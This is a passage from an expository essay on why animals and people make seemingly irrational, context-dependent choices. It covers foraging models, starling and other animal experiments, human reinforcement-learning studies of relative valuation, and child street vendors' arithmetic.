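In the winter example, whether the cycle appears depends on the bird's reserves. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that choices can violate both rules even if the animal simply maximises its rate of food gain. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that the current options help predict those in the near future and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

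Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bird gains 1 unit of energy a minute by feeding elsewhere. It finds two of the foods below, and can eat both if the second is still there when it finishes the first.

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Vanishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 units | 2 minutes | ½ minute |
| B | 4 units | 1 minute | 2½ minutes |
| C | 9 units | 3 minutes | 1½ minutes |

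- With A and B on offer, the bird should start with A. B will still be there afterwards, which makes 10 units in three minutes. If it starts with B, A vanishes, and the bird gets 4 units plus 2 from feeding elsewhere.
- With B and C, it should start with B. It then gets both foods, or 13 units in four minutes. Starting with C would give it 9 units plus 1 from elsewhere.
- With A and C, it can have only one of them. C gives 9 units in three minutes, while A gives 6 plus 1 from elsewhere, so it should take C.

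The bird takes A before B, B before C, and C before A.

This could not happen if all the foods took equally long to handle. Let v be the energy that a food adds beyond what the bird would earn elsewhere in the same time, and r the chance that the food is still there after the bird has eaten another one. Starting with food 1 is worth v₁ + r₂v₂, and starting with food 2 is worth v₂ + r₁v₁. The bird should therefore start with food 1 whenever

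v₁(1 − r₁) > v₂(1 − r₂)

Each side is the expected loss from leaving that food until later. If handling times are equal, every food has a single expected loss and the choices are transitive. If they differ, r depends on which food the bird eats first, so a food no longer has a single expected loss.

Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who thinks the choices in the 2014 result only seem to break the rules because there are really more than three options. In the example above, "A with B still to come" is a different option from "A alone". He is right about the model, but an experimenter who sees only which food an animal takes first can't tell these options apart without knowing what the animal expects.

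Those expectations may also be wrong. Fawcett and colleagues point out that in most tests of this kind, the options on offer do not predict later ones, but an animal may behave as if they did. A rule that works in the wild would then produce mistakes in the laboratory. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who has found violations of independence in a slime mould, suggests in the same article that animals in nature rarely face all their options at once, and usually decide whether to eat one item or keep looking.

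### Starlings and inferior options

Several experimenters had reported that adding an inferior option, called a decoy, changed how animals chose between two better ones. Decoys affect people similarly, and psychologists often conclude that people value an option by comparing it with the others available. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected a simpler cause in animals. Experimenters can describe the options to people but have to train animals by letting them sample the options, and if the options are food, the training changes how much the animals have eaten.

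The starlings pecked at coloured keys, each of which delivered a certain amount of food after a certain delay. Every trial ended with a 60-second pause.

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 units | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 units | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

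Starlings judge food sources mainly by the ratio of food to delay, so they should find the large and quick options about equally attractive and both decoys unattractive. But the slow decoy supplies about four times as much food per trial as the small one, so birds that train with the slow decoy are better fed.

In the first experiment, ten starlings chose between the large and the quick option with no decoy present. They received free food equal to what the slow decoy would have supplied in one treatment and what the small decoy would have supplied in the other. They preferred the large option in both treatments, but significantly more strongly when they got less free food, so a difference in feeding was enough to change their choices.

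The second experiment used real decoys and two groups of six birds. Each bird trained with the slow decoy in one treatment and the small decoy in the other. One group received extra food to make its total intake equal in both treatments, and its preference between the large and quick options did not change detectably. Without this correction, the other group tended to prefer the large option more strongly after training with the small decoy, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

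Schuck-Paim and colleagues also tested regularity, a weak form of independence under which adding an option cannot make an animal choose an existing one more often. Within each treatment, it made no difference whether the decoy was present at the moment of choice. Regularity appeared to be violated when choices were compared across treatments. In the uncorrected group, the quick option's share of choices was higher when the slow decoy was also on offer than when birds trained with the small decoy chose between two options. The decoys seem to have influenced choices through what the birds ate during training.

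With only six birds in a group, the failure to find an effect after the correction is weak evidence. The direction of the effect in the uncorrected birds is more persuasive. Theories in which animals compare options feature by feature predict that the slow decoy should increase preference for the large option, which gives the same amount of food sooner. The uncorrected birds instead shifted away from the large option, as the first experiment suggested they would.

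Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain the pattern with a curve on which each extra unit of food benefits a hungry bird more than a well-fed one. The large option always gives three units more than the quick one. Starlings don't always take the better option, but they may take it more reliably when they are hungry because they have more to lose from a mistake. Better-fed birds were also slower to start pecking, so they may just have been less attentive. Monkeys seem to follow a similar pattern. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey called Ada whose choices among pairs of foods formed several cycles when she was full.

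The same cause might explain two earlier findings. In one study, grey jays that had collected about 62 raisins during training were less willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins than jays that had collected about 25. The experimenter attributed this to the options the jays had seen before, but the jays that had collected fewer raisins also had smaller stores and so more reason to take a risk.

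In the other study, hummingbirds shifted towards the more rewarding of two artificial flowers when a poor third flower, the decoy, was present. The two main flowers supplied 92.0 and 81.9 joules a second, and the decoy 59.5. If a bird split its visits evenly between the two main flowers and then began making a fifth of all its visits to the decoy, its average intake would fall from about 87 to 81.5 joules a second. Schuck-Paim and colleagues offer both reinterpretations as possibilities that need further testing, and do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals.

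Local learning probably doesn't explain every inconsistent choice. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a cycle of preferences in a nematode worm about a millimetre long. At certain doses, the worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The study traces the cycle to the way these substances affect single sensory neurons. The worms' preferences are inconsistent within a single context, and local learning is not needed to explain them.

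### Food first met when hungry

Hunger can also affect choices long after it has passed. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik reported in 2004 that starlings preferred a food source they had first encountered when hungry, although it was no more profitable than the alternative. Pompilio and colleagues found the same in locusts in 2006. Fawcett and colleagues call this state-dependent valuation learning and cite similar results in fish. In some experiments, animals chose the source they had known when hungry even though the other one was more profitable.

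The difference must come from what the animal learned about the two sources. Its hunger during the test cannot explain the difference by itself, because the animal chooses between both sources in the same condition.

The curve that Schuck-Paim and colleagues used suggests one way this could happen. Suppose an animal's wellbeing is the square root of its reserves. A hungry animal with 4 units finds a meal of 5 at one source, which takes it to 9 and raises its wellbeing by 3 − 2 = 1. On another day the same animal has 16 units and finds a meal of 8 at a different source, which takes it to 24 but raises its wellbeing by only 4.9 − 4 = 0.9. If it remembers how much better each meal made it feel, and not how big the meal was, it will later return to the source that gave 5 units and ignore the one that gave 8.

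This closely matches the argument from local learning. The animal learns about each of the two food sources separately, and the value it remembers for each combines the size of the meal with the animal's own condition when it ate. This causes trouble only when the animal has to choose between them.

However, a preference between two sources that yield the same amount of food is consistent with a single utility function, which could rank one source above the other. Cases where the animal chooses the source that yields less food are stronger evidence against such a function. If the animal prefers more food to less when it has learned about both sources in the same condition, that preference conflicts with its choices between sources it learned about in different conditions.

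Fawcett and colleagues describe simulations that could explain why animals evolved to learn in this way. The simulated environments alternate slowly between rich and poor periods. The best food source differs between the two, and the animal cannot directly observe which period it is in. In these simulations, natural selection favoured animals that learned more strongly from food they ate when their reserves were low, because low reserves suggest a poor period, when a wrong choice is most dangerous. If an experimenter makes an animal hungry one day and feeds it well the next, its reserves no longer indicate whether the environment is rich or poor, so the bias no longer helps.

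Previous conditions can also affect how an animal responds to a single food source. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a source that now gives 20% than bees that have only ever had 20%. Researchers have found such effects in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, chickens or pigeons. It is not clear whether these species differ because of how they live or how their brains work.

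### Information that starlings could not use

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, studied a habit that loses starlings much more food. Their birds chose between two options, each of which gave either food or nothing after ten seconds. One gave food 20% of the time, and a signal immediately after the choice showed whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but the birds had to wait to find out. The information was useless because nothing a bird did after choosing could change the outcome.

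The six starlings nonetheless came to choose the informative option 99.9% of the time, and so missed 60% of the food they could have had. Vasconcelos and colleagues then lowered that option's chance of giving food. At 10%, the birds still chose it almost every time and missed 80% of the available food. At 5%, they chose it about three quarters of the time. They switched to the other option when the informative one never gave food.

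The birds had learned what each signal meant, so ignorance does not explain their preference. When they could choose directly between the signals, they picked the one that always meant food over the uncertain ones in 83% to 89% of trials, and picked the one that always meant no food only about 5% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the experiment to hunting. Suppose a predator spends s seconds searching for each prey, t seconds chasing it, and h seconds eating it if the chase succeeds, which happens with probability p. If every chase runs its full course, the predator catches

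p / (s + t + ph)

prey per second. But a predator that can see at once that its prey will escape gives up and loses no time on it. Only successful chases then take t seconds, and the rate is

p / (s + pt + ph)

If the predator ignores search time, the second rate becomes 1 / (t + h), which does not depend on p. This is higher than the first rate, which becomes p / (t + ph), unless capture is certain. An animal that values options in this way will prefer early information however rarely it brings food, as the starlings did until the chance of a reward became very small. The rule fails in the laboratory because a starling there cannot leave when it learns that no food is coming.

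Another experiment supports this account. When the signal came just before the outcome, and so would have saved almost no time in a hunt, the birds did not develop the strong preference for the option that was less likely to give food.

The explanation depends heavily on ignoring search time. With a ten-second chase, prey that the predator catches 20% of the time and can abandon at once give a higher overall rate than prey that it catches 50% of the time only if

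0.2 / (s + 2 + 0.2h) > 0.5 / (s + 10 + 0.5h)

This simplifies to s < 3⅓ seconds. If the predator takes longer than that to find its next prey, which seems likely for most hunters, the preference would lose food in the wild too. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that animals learn the value of each option relative to the same background, so search time cancels out when they compare options. This may explain why starlings ignore search time, but it doesn't explain why ignoring it would benefit them.

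The rule is easier to justify if prey turn up one at a time, as Latty suggested they usually do. The predator then only has to decide whether chasing this prey is better than searching for another, and the time it has already spent searching doesn't matter. It loses almost nothing by trying a prey that it can abandon at once. The starlings' behaviour fits this idea, because how quickly they accepted each option when it appeared alone predicted which one they chose when both appeared together.

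The starlings' preference for early information does not by itself break any rule of coherence, since a utility function that gave enough weight to knowing the outcome early could describe it. But the birds lose food because they apply this way of valuing options in a setting where they cannot act on what they learn. This failure can be explained without two learning contexts whose values conflict, unlike the preference for food sources first encountered when hungry.

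### Flies and fish that choose consistently

Many animals do choose consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered male flies a choice between females from ten inbred lines. The females in each line were genetically identical, so the researchers could present the same choice many times. They tested all 45 pairs of lines, then checked all 120 sets of three lines for transitivity. The males' choices were transitive in 95% of these sets, compared with about 75% expected from random choices. Repeating the experiment also gave 95%, and males from an unrelated strain reached 99%. The choices remained transitive when the males could not see the females, and also when they could not detect certain chemicals on the females' bodies.

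The choices also seem to have benefited the males. Except for one unpopular but highly fertile line, the lines they mated with most often tended to produce the most offspring. But mating also depended on the females, and some lines accepted males more readily than others. After the researchers adjusted for this, the males' choices were still mostly transitive but no longer predicted the number of offspring.

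Each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the group. A group's choices can be transitive even when some members' choices are not, and vice versa. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* partly addresses this problem by testing individual females with three males each. Of 40 females, 36 had transitive preferences, compared with the 30 expected by chance.

Transitive choices between pairs are a fairly weak test of whether an animal maximises utility. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* points out that they do not show whether the animal prefers more of a good thing to less. That study varied both the amounts and the kinds of bacteria on offer and found that the worms chose as if they were maximising a utility function. But the same species' preferences among three odours formed a cycle, so whether an animal chooses coherently can depend on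 the options it faces.

The starlings in an experiment by Bateson (2002) also showed no general violation of transitivity or regularity. They chose among three food sources, one that gave a fixed number of pellets and two that gave numbers that varied to different degrees. None of these results conflicts with the argument from local learning, because none of the animals had to compare options it had learned about in different settings.

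### Present hunger and past hunger

A starling's hunger when it chooses can affect its choice by changing what it needs, and its hunger during earlier learning can affect the choice by changing what it learned. An experimenter can separate these effects by varying hunger independently during learning and during the choice.

The decoy experiment did not separate hunger during learning from hunger during choice. Its birds learned new key colours in each treatment, so they were hungrier at both stages when they trained with the small decoy. But there is some evidence that present hunger affected their choices. In the group without extra food, the preference for the large option grew faster over a session when the birds were training with the small decoy, as the difference in how much they had eaten built up. When extra food removed that difference, the preference grew at about the same rate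 in both treatments. A value learned earlier would not be expected to change in this way within a few hours.

If two starlings choose differently only because one is hungrier, feeding them equally should remove the difference. It would not remove a difference in what they learned, because each bird would still give each source the value it learned at first. How long that difference lasts depends on whether later experience corrects the old values. According to the argument from local learning, a bird that often eats from both sources when equally hungry should gradually stop favouring the one it first found when hungry.

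## Values learned among one set of options and used in another

Starlings that first find a food source when they are hungry still prefer it later, because what they remember depends partly on their condition at the time. Studies of people have mostly examined the effect of the other options available during learning. Participants learn about options presented in separate groups, then choose between options from different groups. This is the most direct test of the argument from local learning in people, because the experimenter controls what participants learn about each option and which options they have already compared.

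### Learning from payoffs

These experiments use bandit tasks, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A person repeatedly chooses between symbols on a screen, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that she isn't told. She has to learn from the payoffs which symbol is better. In versions with full feedback, she also sees what the other symbol would have paid.

The usual model of this learning keeps one number for each option, its value Q, and revises it after every payoff r:

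Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far each payoff moves the value. If α is 0.2 and an option that starts at Q = 0 pays 10 points, then 10 again, then nothing, its value goes to 2, then 3.6, then 2.88. After many trials the value hovers around the option's average payoff, which is 7.5 for an option that pays 10 points three times in four. The rule suits a bounded learner because it doesn't require remembering individual payoffs.

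A second formula turns values into choices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

If A and B have the same value, the person picks each half the time. The more A's value exceeds B's, the more often she picks A, and β determines how sensitive she is to the difference.

If r is the number of points, an option's value does not depend on which options appeared next to it. Someone who learned this way could compare options from different groups as reliably as options from the same group.

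### New pairs from old options

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, found that people do not learn this way. Participants learned about two pairs of symbols with full feedback, then suddenly had to choose between one symbol from each pair. The symbols differed only in their chance of reward.

| Chances in the first pair | Chances in the second pair | Test | First choice in the test |
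|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 50% and 30% | 70% against 50%, the better option of each pair | No preference |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 60% | 80% against 80% | The option learned beside 20% |
| 60% and 10% | 80% and 70% | 60% against 80% | The 60% option |

The first result might only mean that the sudden change confused people. Confusion cannot explain the other two, because it would not push everyone in the same direction. In the last result, people preferred an option that paid less often than the 80% option. They had learned it beside a very poor option, and had learned the 80% option beside one that was almost as good. Klein and colleagues compare them to a diner who knows a medium-quality wine from restaurants where every other wine is worse, and who orders it over a better wine in a new restaurant.

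Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, varied the size of the payoffs as well. Their 60 participants learned about four fixed pairs of symbols. With one pair they could win €1, with another they could win 10 cents, and with the other two they could lose €1 or 10 cents respectively. The better symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of the good outcome, and the other had a 25% chance. Participants then chose between the two symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback, so they could not learn anything new during the test.

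The better symbol of the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of the €1 pair was worth 25 cents. Yet in the test, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71% of the trials where it appeared and the 25-cent symbol in only 41%. They also chose the better symbol of the small-loss pair, which could never win anything, more often than the worse symbol of the small-gain pair, which could never lose anything. People showed the same preferences when they chose directly between the two symbols in each comparison.

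A larger 2021 study by Bavard and other colleagues used only gains. Molinaro and Collins (2023) summarise its results in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. Each of 800 people completed one of eight versions of the task, in which some pairs of options paid 10 points or nothing and others paid 1 point or nothing. In the crucial test, people chose between an option worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75, and they picked the better option only 42% of the time.

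### The same test in eleven countries

Most of this evidence came from rich Western countries. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated one version of the 2021 task with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Local researchers gave the instructions in each country's official language. They based the value of a point on the price of a lunch at the local university, so that the payments would matter about equally in every country.

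Each person first learned about eight symbols in four fixed pairs. Symbols in two of the pairs gave 10 points or nothing, and symbols in the other two gave 1 point or nothing. In every pair, one symbol gave points 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each pair appeared 30 times with full feedback. People learned equally well in both kinds of pair, choosing the better symbol about 80% of the time.

The researchers then rearranged the symbols into four new pairs and showed each pair 30 times without feedback. In a final task, the participants faced the same four choices, but with the points and chances written on cards in place of the symbols. The results for three of the choices were as follows.

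| Choice | Average points | Correct after learning | Correct when described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points at 75%, or 1 point at 25% | 7.5 or 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 points at 75%, or 1 point at 75% | 7.5 or 0.75 | 56% | 90% |
| 10 points at 25%, or 1 point at 75% | 2.5 or 0.75 | 33% | 60% |

In the last row, people who had learned about the symbols from experience chose correctly only a third of the time. The rate was below 50% in every country, and Anllo and colleagues found no reliable differences between countries. When the cards described the same choice, the rate was above 50% in every country but varied considerably between countries.

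The second row is just as hard to reconcile with the simple learning rule. Both symbols paid out equally often, but people barely preferred the one that paid ten times as much. They had no trouble with the same choice on the cards.

Risk aversion probably doesn't explain why people chose 1 point at 75%, the safer option, because the same people mostly took the riskier option when they could read the odds. Anllo and colleagues estimated how strongly each person discounted the 10-point prize in each task. In the described task, the typical Chilean participant treated 10 points as worth about 2.8, which makes a 25% chance of winning them worth 0.7 points and the choice in the last row nearly a toss-up. The typical Israeli participant treated them as worth about 6.2. If risk aversion explained both tasks, the people who discounted the prize most in the described task should also have done so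 after learning, but the two estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

Another possibility is that people who learn from experience give too little weight to unlikely events. To prefer 1 point at 75% for this reason alone, a person would have to treat a 25% chance of 10 points as if it were less than 7.5%. Earlier experiments have found far smaller distortions. Underweighting unlikely events would also not explain the equal learning in large and small pairs.

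The study is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one culture. However, the participants were 24 years old on average, and almost all had been to university. With about 50 people per country, the study could have missed modest differences between countries. Anllo and colleagues also chose a version of the task that produces an unusually large effect. In 2021, people who completed that version chose correctly only about 23% of the time, compared with 42% across all eight versions.

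The stakes were also small. A person who always chose wrongly in the last row lost an average of 1.75 points per trial, or 52.5 points over 30 trials, which was worth about 24 euro cents at the average exchange rate. People might try harder to remember the size of payoffs if mistakes cost them more.

### When the preference reverses

The leading explanation is range normalisation, which means storing an outcome as its position between the worst and best outcomes of its context, and not as its absolute size:

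position = (r − worst) / (best − worst)

A payoff of 10 in a pair that pays 10 or 0 counts as 1, and so does a payoff of 1 in a pair that pays 1 or 0. A person who stored only these relative values could not tell which pair paid more.

People are not that forgetful. The model that best fitted the choices in the 2018 experiment mixed relative with absolute payoffs, and it did better than a model with only one of them. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, use a similar mixture, in which the learner compares each outcome with two ranges:

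stored outcome = (1 − ω) × (position in the overall range) + ω × (position in the local range)

The weight ω is 0 for someone who ignores the context and 1 for someone who considers only the context. In the eleven-country task, the overall range is 0 to 10 points.

- The symbol that pays 10 points at 25% belongs to a pair with the same range of 0 to 10. Its payoff counts as 1 on both scales, so its value is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 whatever ω is.
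- The symbol that pays 1 point at 75% scores 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 on the overall range and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 on the range of its pair. Its value is 0.075 × (1 − ω) + 0.75 × ω, or 0.075 + 0.675ω.

The two values are equal when ω = 0.175/0.675, or about 0.26. When ω is higher, the person prefers the symbol worth less than a third as much as the other.

| ω | Value of 10 points at 25% | Value of 1 point at 75% |
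|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

This calculation assumes that the person knows both ranges from the start and has learned each symbol's average exactly. It also bases a pair's range on every outcome the pair can produce, while Hayes and Touchard use only the outcomes shown on that trial. The most important assumption is that 10 points are worth ten times as much as 1 point. If subjective value grew with the square root of the points, the reversal would occur at an ω of only about 0.025, because the two options would be almost equally attractive before context had any effect. The 60% result on the cards suggests that many people were close to indifferent, so even a slight influence of context could have led them to choose the wrong symbol.

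The second row of the results suggests that the influence was more than slight. For 10 points at 75% against 1 point at 75%, the values are 0.75 and 0.075 + 0.675ω, which are equal only when ω is 1. A rate of 56% therefore points to a high ω. A rough check is to treat all 561 people as a single chooser who follows the choice formula above. With ω = 0.8 and β = 1.9, the formula reproduces the 56% and the 33%, and predicts 74% for the first row, against an actual 70%. It also predicts about 70% correct choices in the original pairs, which is somewhat too low.

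A person who stores values in this way will not necessarily choose in cycles. Each symbol still has a single number, so her choices among symbols can be transitive, and a utility function that assigned numbers to symbols would describe them. But although she picks the symbol that earns her more points within each pair, she often picks the one that earns fewer when the symbols come from different pairs. No utility function that depends only on points and their chances fits both patterns, so her choices show cross-context incoherence. The contrast with the cards also resembles a failure of procedural invariance, although the two tasks are not quite equivalent, because a person who learns from experience has to estimate the chances that are shown on the cards.

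### What relative storage is good for

Relative storage makes it easier to learn about pairs with small payoffs. In the eleven-country task, the average payoffs differ by 5 points in a large pair and by only 0.5 in a small one. If a person stores absolute points and her β is 0.3, then under the choice formula she picks the better symbol 82% of the time in the large pair but only 54% in the small one. If she stores positions within each pair, the difference is 0.5 in both, and a β of 3 gives 82% in both. Anllo and colleagues observed equal learning in the two kinds of pair, which fits relative storage.

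Storing outcomes relative to their context also helps people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids losing €1 receives nothing, so if she stores absolute payoffs, she has little reason to repeat the choice. If she stores the outcome as the best available in its context, avoiding the loss counts as a success. In the 2018 experiment, people learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to obtain gains.

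Many neuroscientists think this follows from how brains work. A neuron can fire only so fast, so its firing rate can distinguish small differences more reliably if its whole range covers only the outcomes that are currently possible. Anllo and colleagues add that storing the result of a comparison probably takes less memory than storing a long list of absolute values.

But a learner could have most of these benefits without the incoherence. She could store absolute values and rescale them only when she chooses, for example by dividing the difference between two values by their sum. She would then choose equally well between two small gains and between two large ones, and still choose correctly when options from different pairs were mixed. Limited precision alone therefore does not force a learner to store relative values. When Bavard and colleagues tested such a model, however, it fitted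 people's choices worse than the one that rescales payoffs as they are learned.

Lack of information doesn't explain the effect either. Relative valuation was stronger when people saw the payoffs of both symbols, and among people who understood the structure of the task. Molinaro and Collins found a similar pattern in the 2021 data. Context had more influence on people who received full feedback or who saw all the trials of one pair together, both of which make learning easier. So the people with the best chance to learn which symbol in a pair was better were the most likely to misjudge those symbols outside the pair. This fits the first step of the argument from local learning, that feedback corrects a learner only on the choices she faces.

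### A reward for picking the best

Molinaro and Collins propose a simpler mechanism. They think people set themselves the goal of picking the best option available, and feel rewarded when they succeed, whatever the payoff. The learner then updates her values with a mixture of the two rewards:

reward = ω × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × payoff

In most earlier experiments this predicts nearly the same choices as range normalisation. To separate them, Molinaro and Collins ran a new experiment with 50 people and registered their predictions in advance. They used two sets of three symbols, and the symbols in each set paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. Both sets appeared equally often as a trio. The middle symbol also appeared 20 times with only the low symbol in the first set, and 20 times with only the high symbol in the second.

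If people judge each symbol by the range of its whole set, the two middle symbols should seem equally good. But the first was the best available option half the times it appeared, and the second never was. When the test paired the two, people chose the first one 76% of the time. They estimated that it gave about 56 points and the second about 39, although both gave 50. A second group of 55 people behaved the same way.

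Range normalisation could also predict this preference if people treated each pair as a separate context. The first middle symbol would then be at the top of its range when paired with the low symbol, and the second would be at the bottom of its range when paired with the high one. To make people less likely to treat the pairs separately, Molinaro and Collins ran another version in which the unavailable symbol and its payoff stayed on the screen, and the preference remained. Still, the theory's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a context, which it does not specify.

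Neither theory fits everyone. In the 2021 data, the goal model best described about 34% of people and range normalisation 19%, while in the 2018 data the figures were 45% and 52%. The argument from local learning hardly depends on which theory is right, because under both, what a person stores about an option depends on the other options it appeared with.

### Repeating earlier choices

The third explanation is a more serious challenge, because it does without relative values altogether. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that people learn absolute values but also tend to repeat what they have often done. In their model, every option has a value Q, which follows the ordinary learning rule, and a repetition bias B. After each choice, the bias changes by

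B ← B + η(1 − B) for the chosen option, and B ← B + η(0 − B) for the others in its context

The person then chooses according to Q + B. If η is 0.1, choosing the same option ten times in a row raises its bias from 0 to about 0.65, whether or not the option gave any reward.

This can explain the earlier results because the favoured options were usually also those people had chosen most often. People can easily tell an option rewarded 80% of the time from one rewarded 20% of the time, so they soon settle on the better one. If the alternative is rewarded 60% of the time, they take longer to decide and choose the 80% option less often. The same applies to Molinaro and Collins's experiment, where people had good reason to choose the first middle symbol whenever it appeared with the low one, but hardly any reason to choose the second.

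Wagner and colleagues designed one of their tasks to separate repetition from relative value. The options in one pair had 70% and 50% chances of reward, and those in the other had 70% and 40%. Theories of relative value predict that people should prefer the 70% option from the second pair, because it beat its partner by more. But the first pair appeared 50 times and the second only 30, so people chose the first pair's 70% option more often while learning. In the first test choice, 71% of the 49 participants preferred that option. In a similar task where both pairs appeared equally often and the second pair's weaker option was rewarded only about 20% of the time, 73% had preferred the second pair's 70% option.

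This reversal shows that experience with a pair can outweigh relative value. Repetition may not be the reason, because the extra 20 trials also gave people more evidence about the first pair, and they may have preferred an option they were surer about. Wagner and colleagues found that people were more certain about options they had chosen more often. The difference in relative value that experience had to outweigh was also smaller than in the comparison task.

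In a broader comparison of nine new data sets and six old ones, with about 700 people, the model fitted best in 12 and second best in the other three. The old data included those of Klein and colleagues, who had rejected the same explanation in 2017. They had found no sign that people preferred in the test the options they had chosen most often while learning. Their study may have lacked the statistical power to detect this link, since Wagner and colleagues found it reliable mainly when they pooled many experiments.

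Wagner and colleagues did not reanalyse the eleven-country data, which seem difficult for their theory. Repetition could help to explain why people preferred 1 point at 75% to 10 points at 25%, because they had chosen the first symbol in most of its trials and the second in few. It does not explain why people chose 10 points at 75% over 1 point at 75% only 56% of the time. They had picked the better symbol in about 80% of trials in both kinds of pair, so they had chosen these two symbols about equally often. The repetition biases should therefore roughly cancel out, and the absolute values should strongly favour 10 points. The 2021 study also tested a model with an added habit, and concluded that habit alone could not account for payoffs of such different sizes. Wagner and colleagues reply that the habit in that model was on a much smaller scale than the values and worked somewhat differently.

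If repetition explains most of the effect, a person may know what each option is worth and still choose inconsistently. Some psychologists treat such habits as a separate system from the one that learns values. But people in these experiments also rated the options they had chosen more often as more valuable, even when the payoffs were the same. So repetition may distort people's beliefs about an option's value as well as their choices.

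### Distorted before any choice

One way to separate values from habits is to ask people what options are worth before they choose between them. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, did this with 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online. In each of 48 rounds, participants learned the values of three coloured coins. A typical round had coins worth 50 and 45 points and a third worth either 18 or 40. The coins appeared one at a time, three times each, with their values shown as clouds of moving dots. Participants then estimated the value of each coin before choosing between two or three of them.

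People gave lower estimates for the two best coins when the third coin was worth 40 than when it was worth 18. They had collected every coin equally often and had not yet made any choices, so a habit of choosing certain coins cannot explain the difference. The estimates still tracked the real values closely, with an average correlation of about 0.97.

The later choices showed that the shift came from learning. People's preference between the two best coins stayed the same when the third coin was also on offer, whereas it should have changed if they were rescaling values according to the coins in front of them. This supports the argument from local learning, in which context affects what a person stores and the effect lasts after the original options are gone.

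Range normalisation does not fit the direction of the shift well. By the formula above, the 50-point coin should score 1 in both contexts because it is the best coin in each, while the 45-point coin should fall from 27/32 (0.84) to 5/10 (0.5). But the estimates for both coins fell. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos suggest that people repeatedly compare pairs of coins in memory, with some errors, and value each coin by how often it wins. In one of their simulations, a 50-point coin wins 83% of its comparisons with an 18-point coin but only 62% with a 40-point coin, so it seems less valuable in the second case.

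Other results count against the simplest form of range normalisation. Wagner and colleagues gave people two options that were each worth 70 points and were each the best in their set. About three quarters of people preferred the one whose alternatives were much worse, although the two should have been valued equally under simple range normalisation. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people valued an option halfway up the range almost as little as the worst one. Range normalisation is therefore best treated as a useful approximation. The evidence that context affects stored values is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

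### When the options meet again

Most of these tests withheld feedback once the options were in new pairs, so people could not correct a mistaken value. Klein and colleagues kept showing the payoffs. When one option in the new pair paid 70% of the time and the other 50%, people began without a preference and learned to favour the better one within several trials, though not very steadily. When both options paid 80% of the time, some of the old preference remained in the second half of the test.

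According to the argument from local learning, conflicts between contexts persist because people seldom have to choose between options from different contexts. The two results fit this argument well. People who were initially indifferent between a better and a worse option earned less as a result, and they soon began to favour the better one. The same people also favoured one of two equally good options, but they had no incentive to stop because this preference didn't reduce their rewards.

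## Learning that does not transfer, in child market sellers and investors

Participants in bandit experiments learn about symbols they have never seen before and will never need again. Outside the laboratory, people often learn in the same setting for years, with plenty of time to notice what it shares with other settings. Yet studies of child market sellers, and of investors who have lived through good and bad years, suggest that much of what people learn stays tied to the setting where they learned it.

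### Street arithmetic in Brazil

In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann describe a study of five street vendors aged 9 to 15 in Recife, north-eastern Brazil. Interviewers posed as customers and asked the children what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewers gave them a formal test based on the same problems, presented as either word problems or bare sums. The children had answered 98.2% of the questions correctly in the street. In the formal test, they got 73.7% of the word problems right but only 36.8% of the bare sums.

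The children also used different methods in the market and in the formal test. When a customer asked a 12-year-old for ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, he worked out that three cost 105 and six cost 210, and kept adding until he reached 350. In the formal test, the children tried to follow the written routines they had learned in school, and often confused the routine for multiplication with the one for addition.

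### A larger test in India

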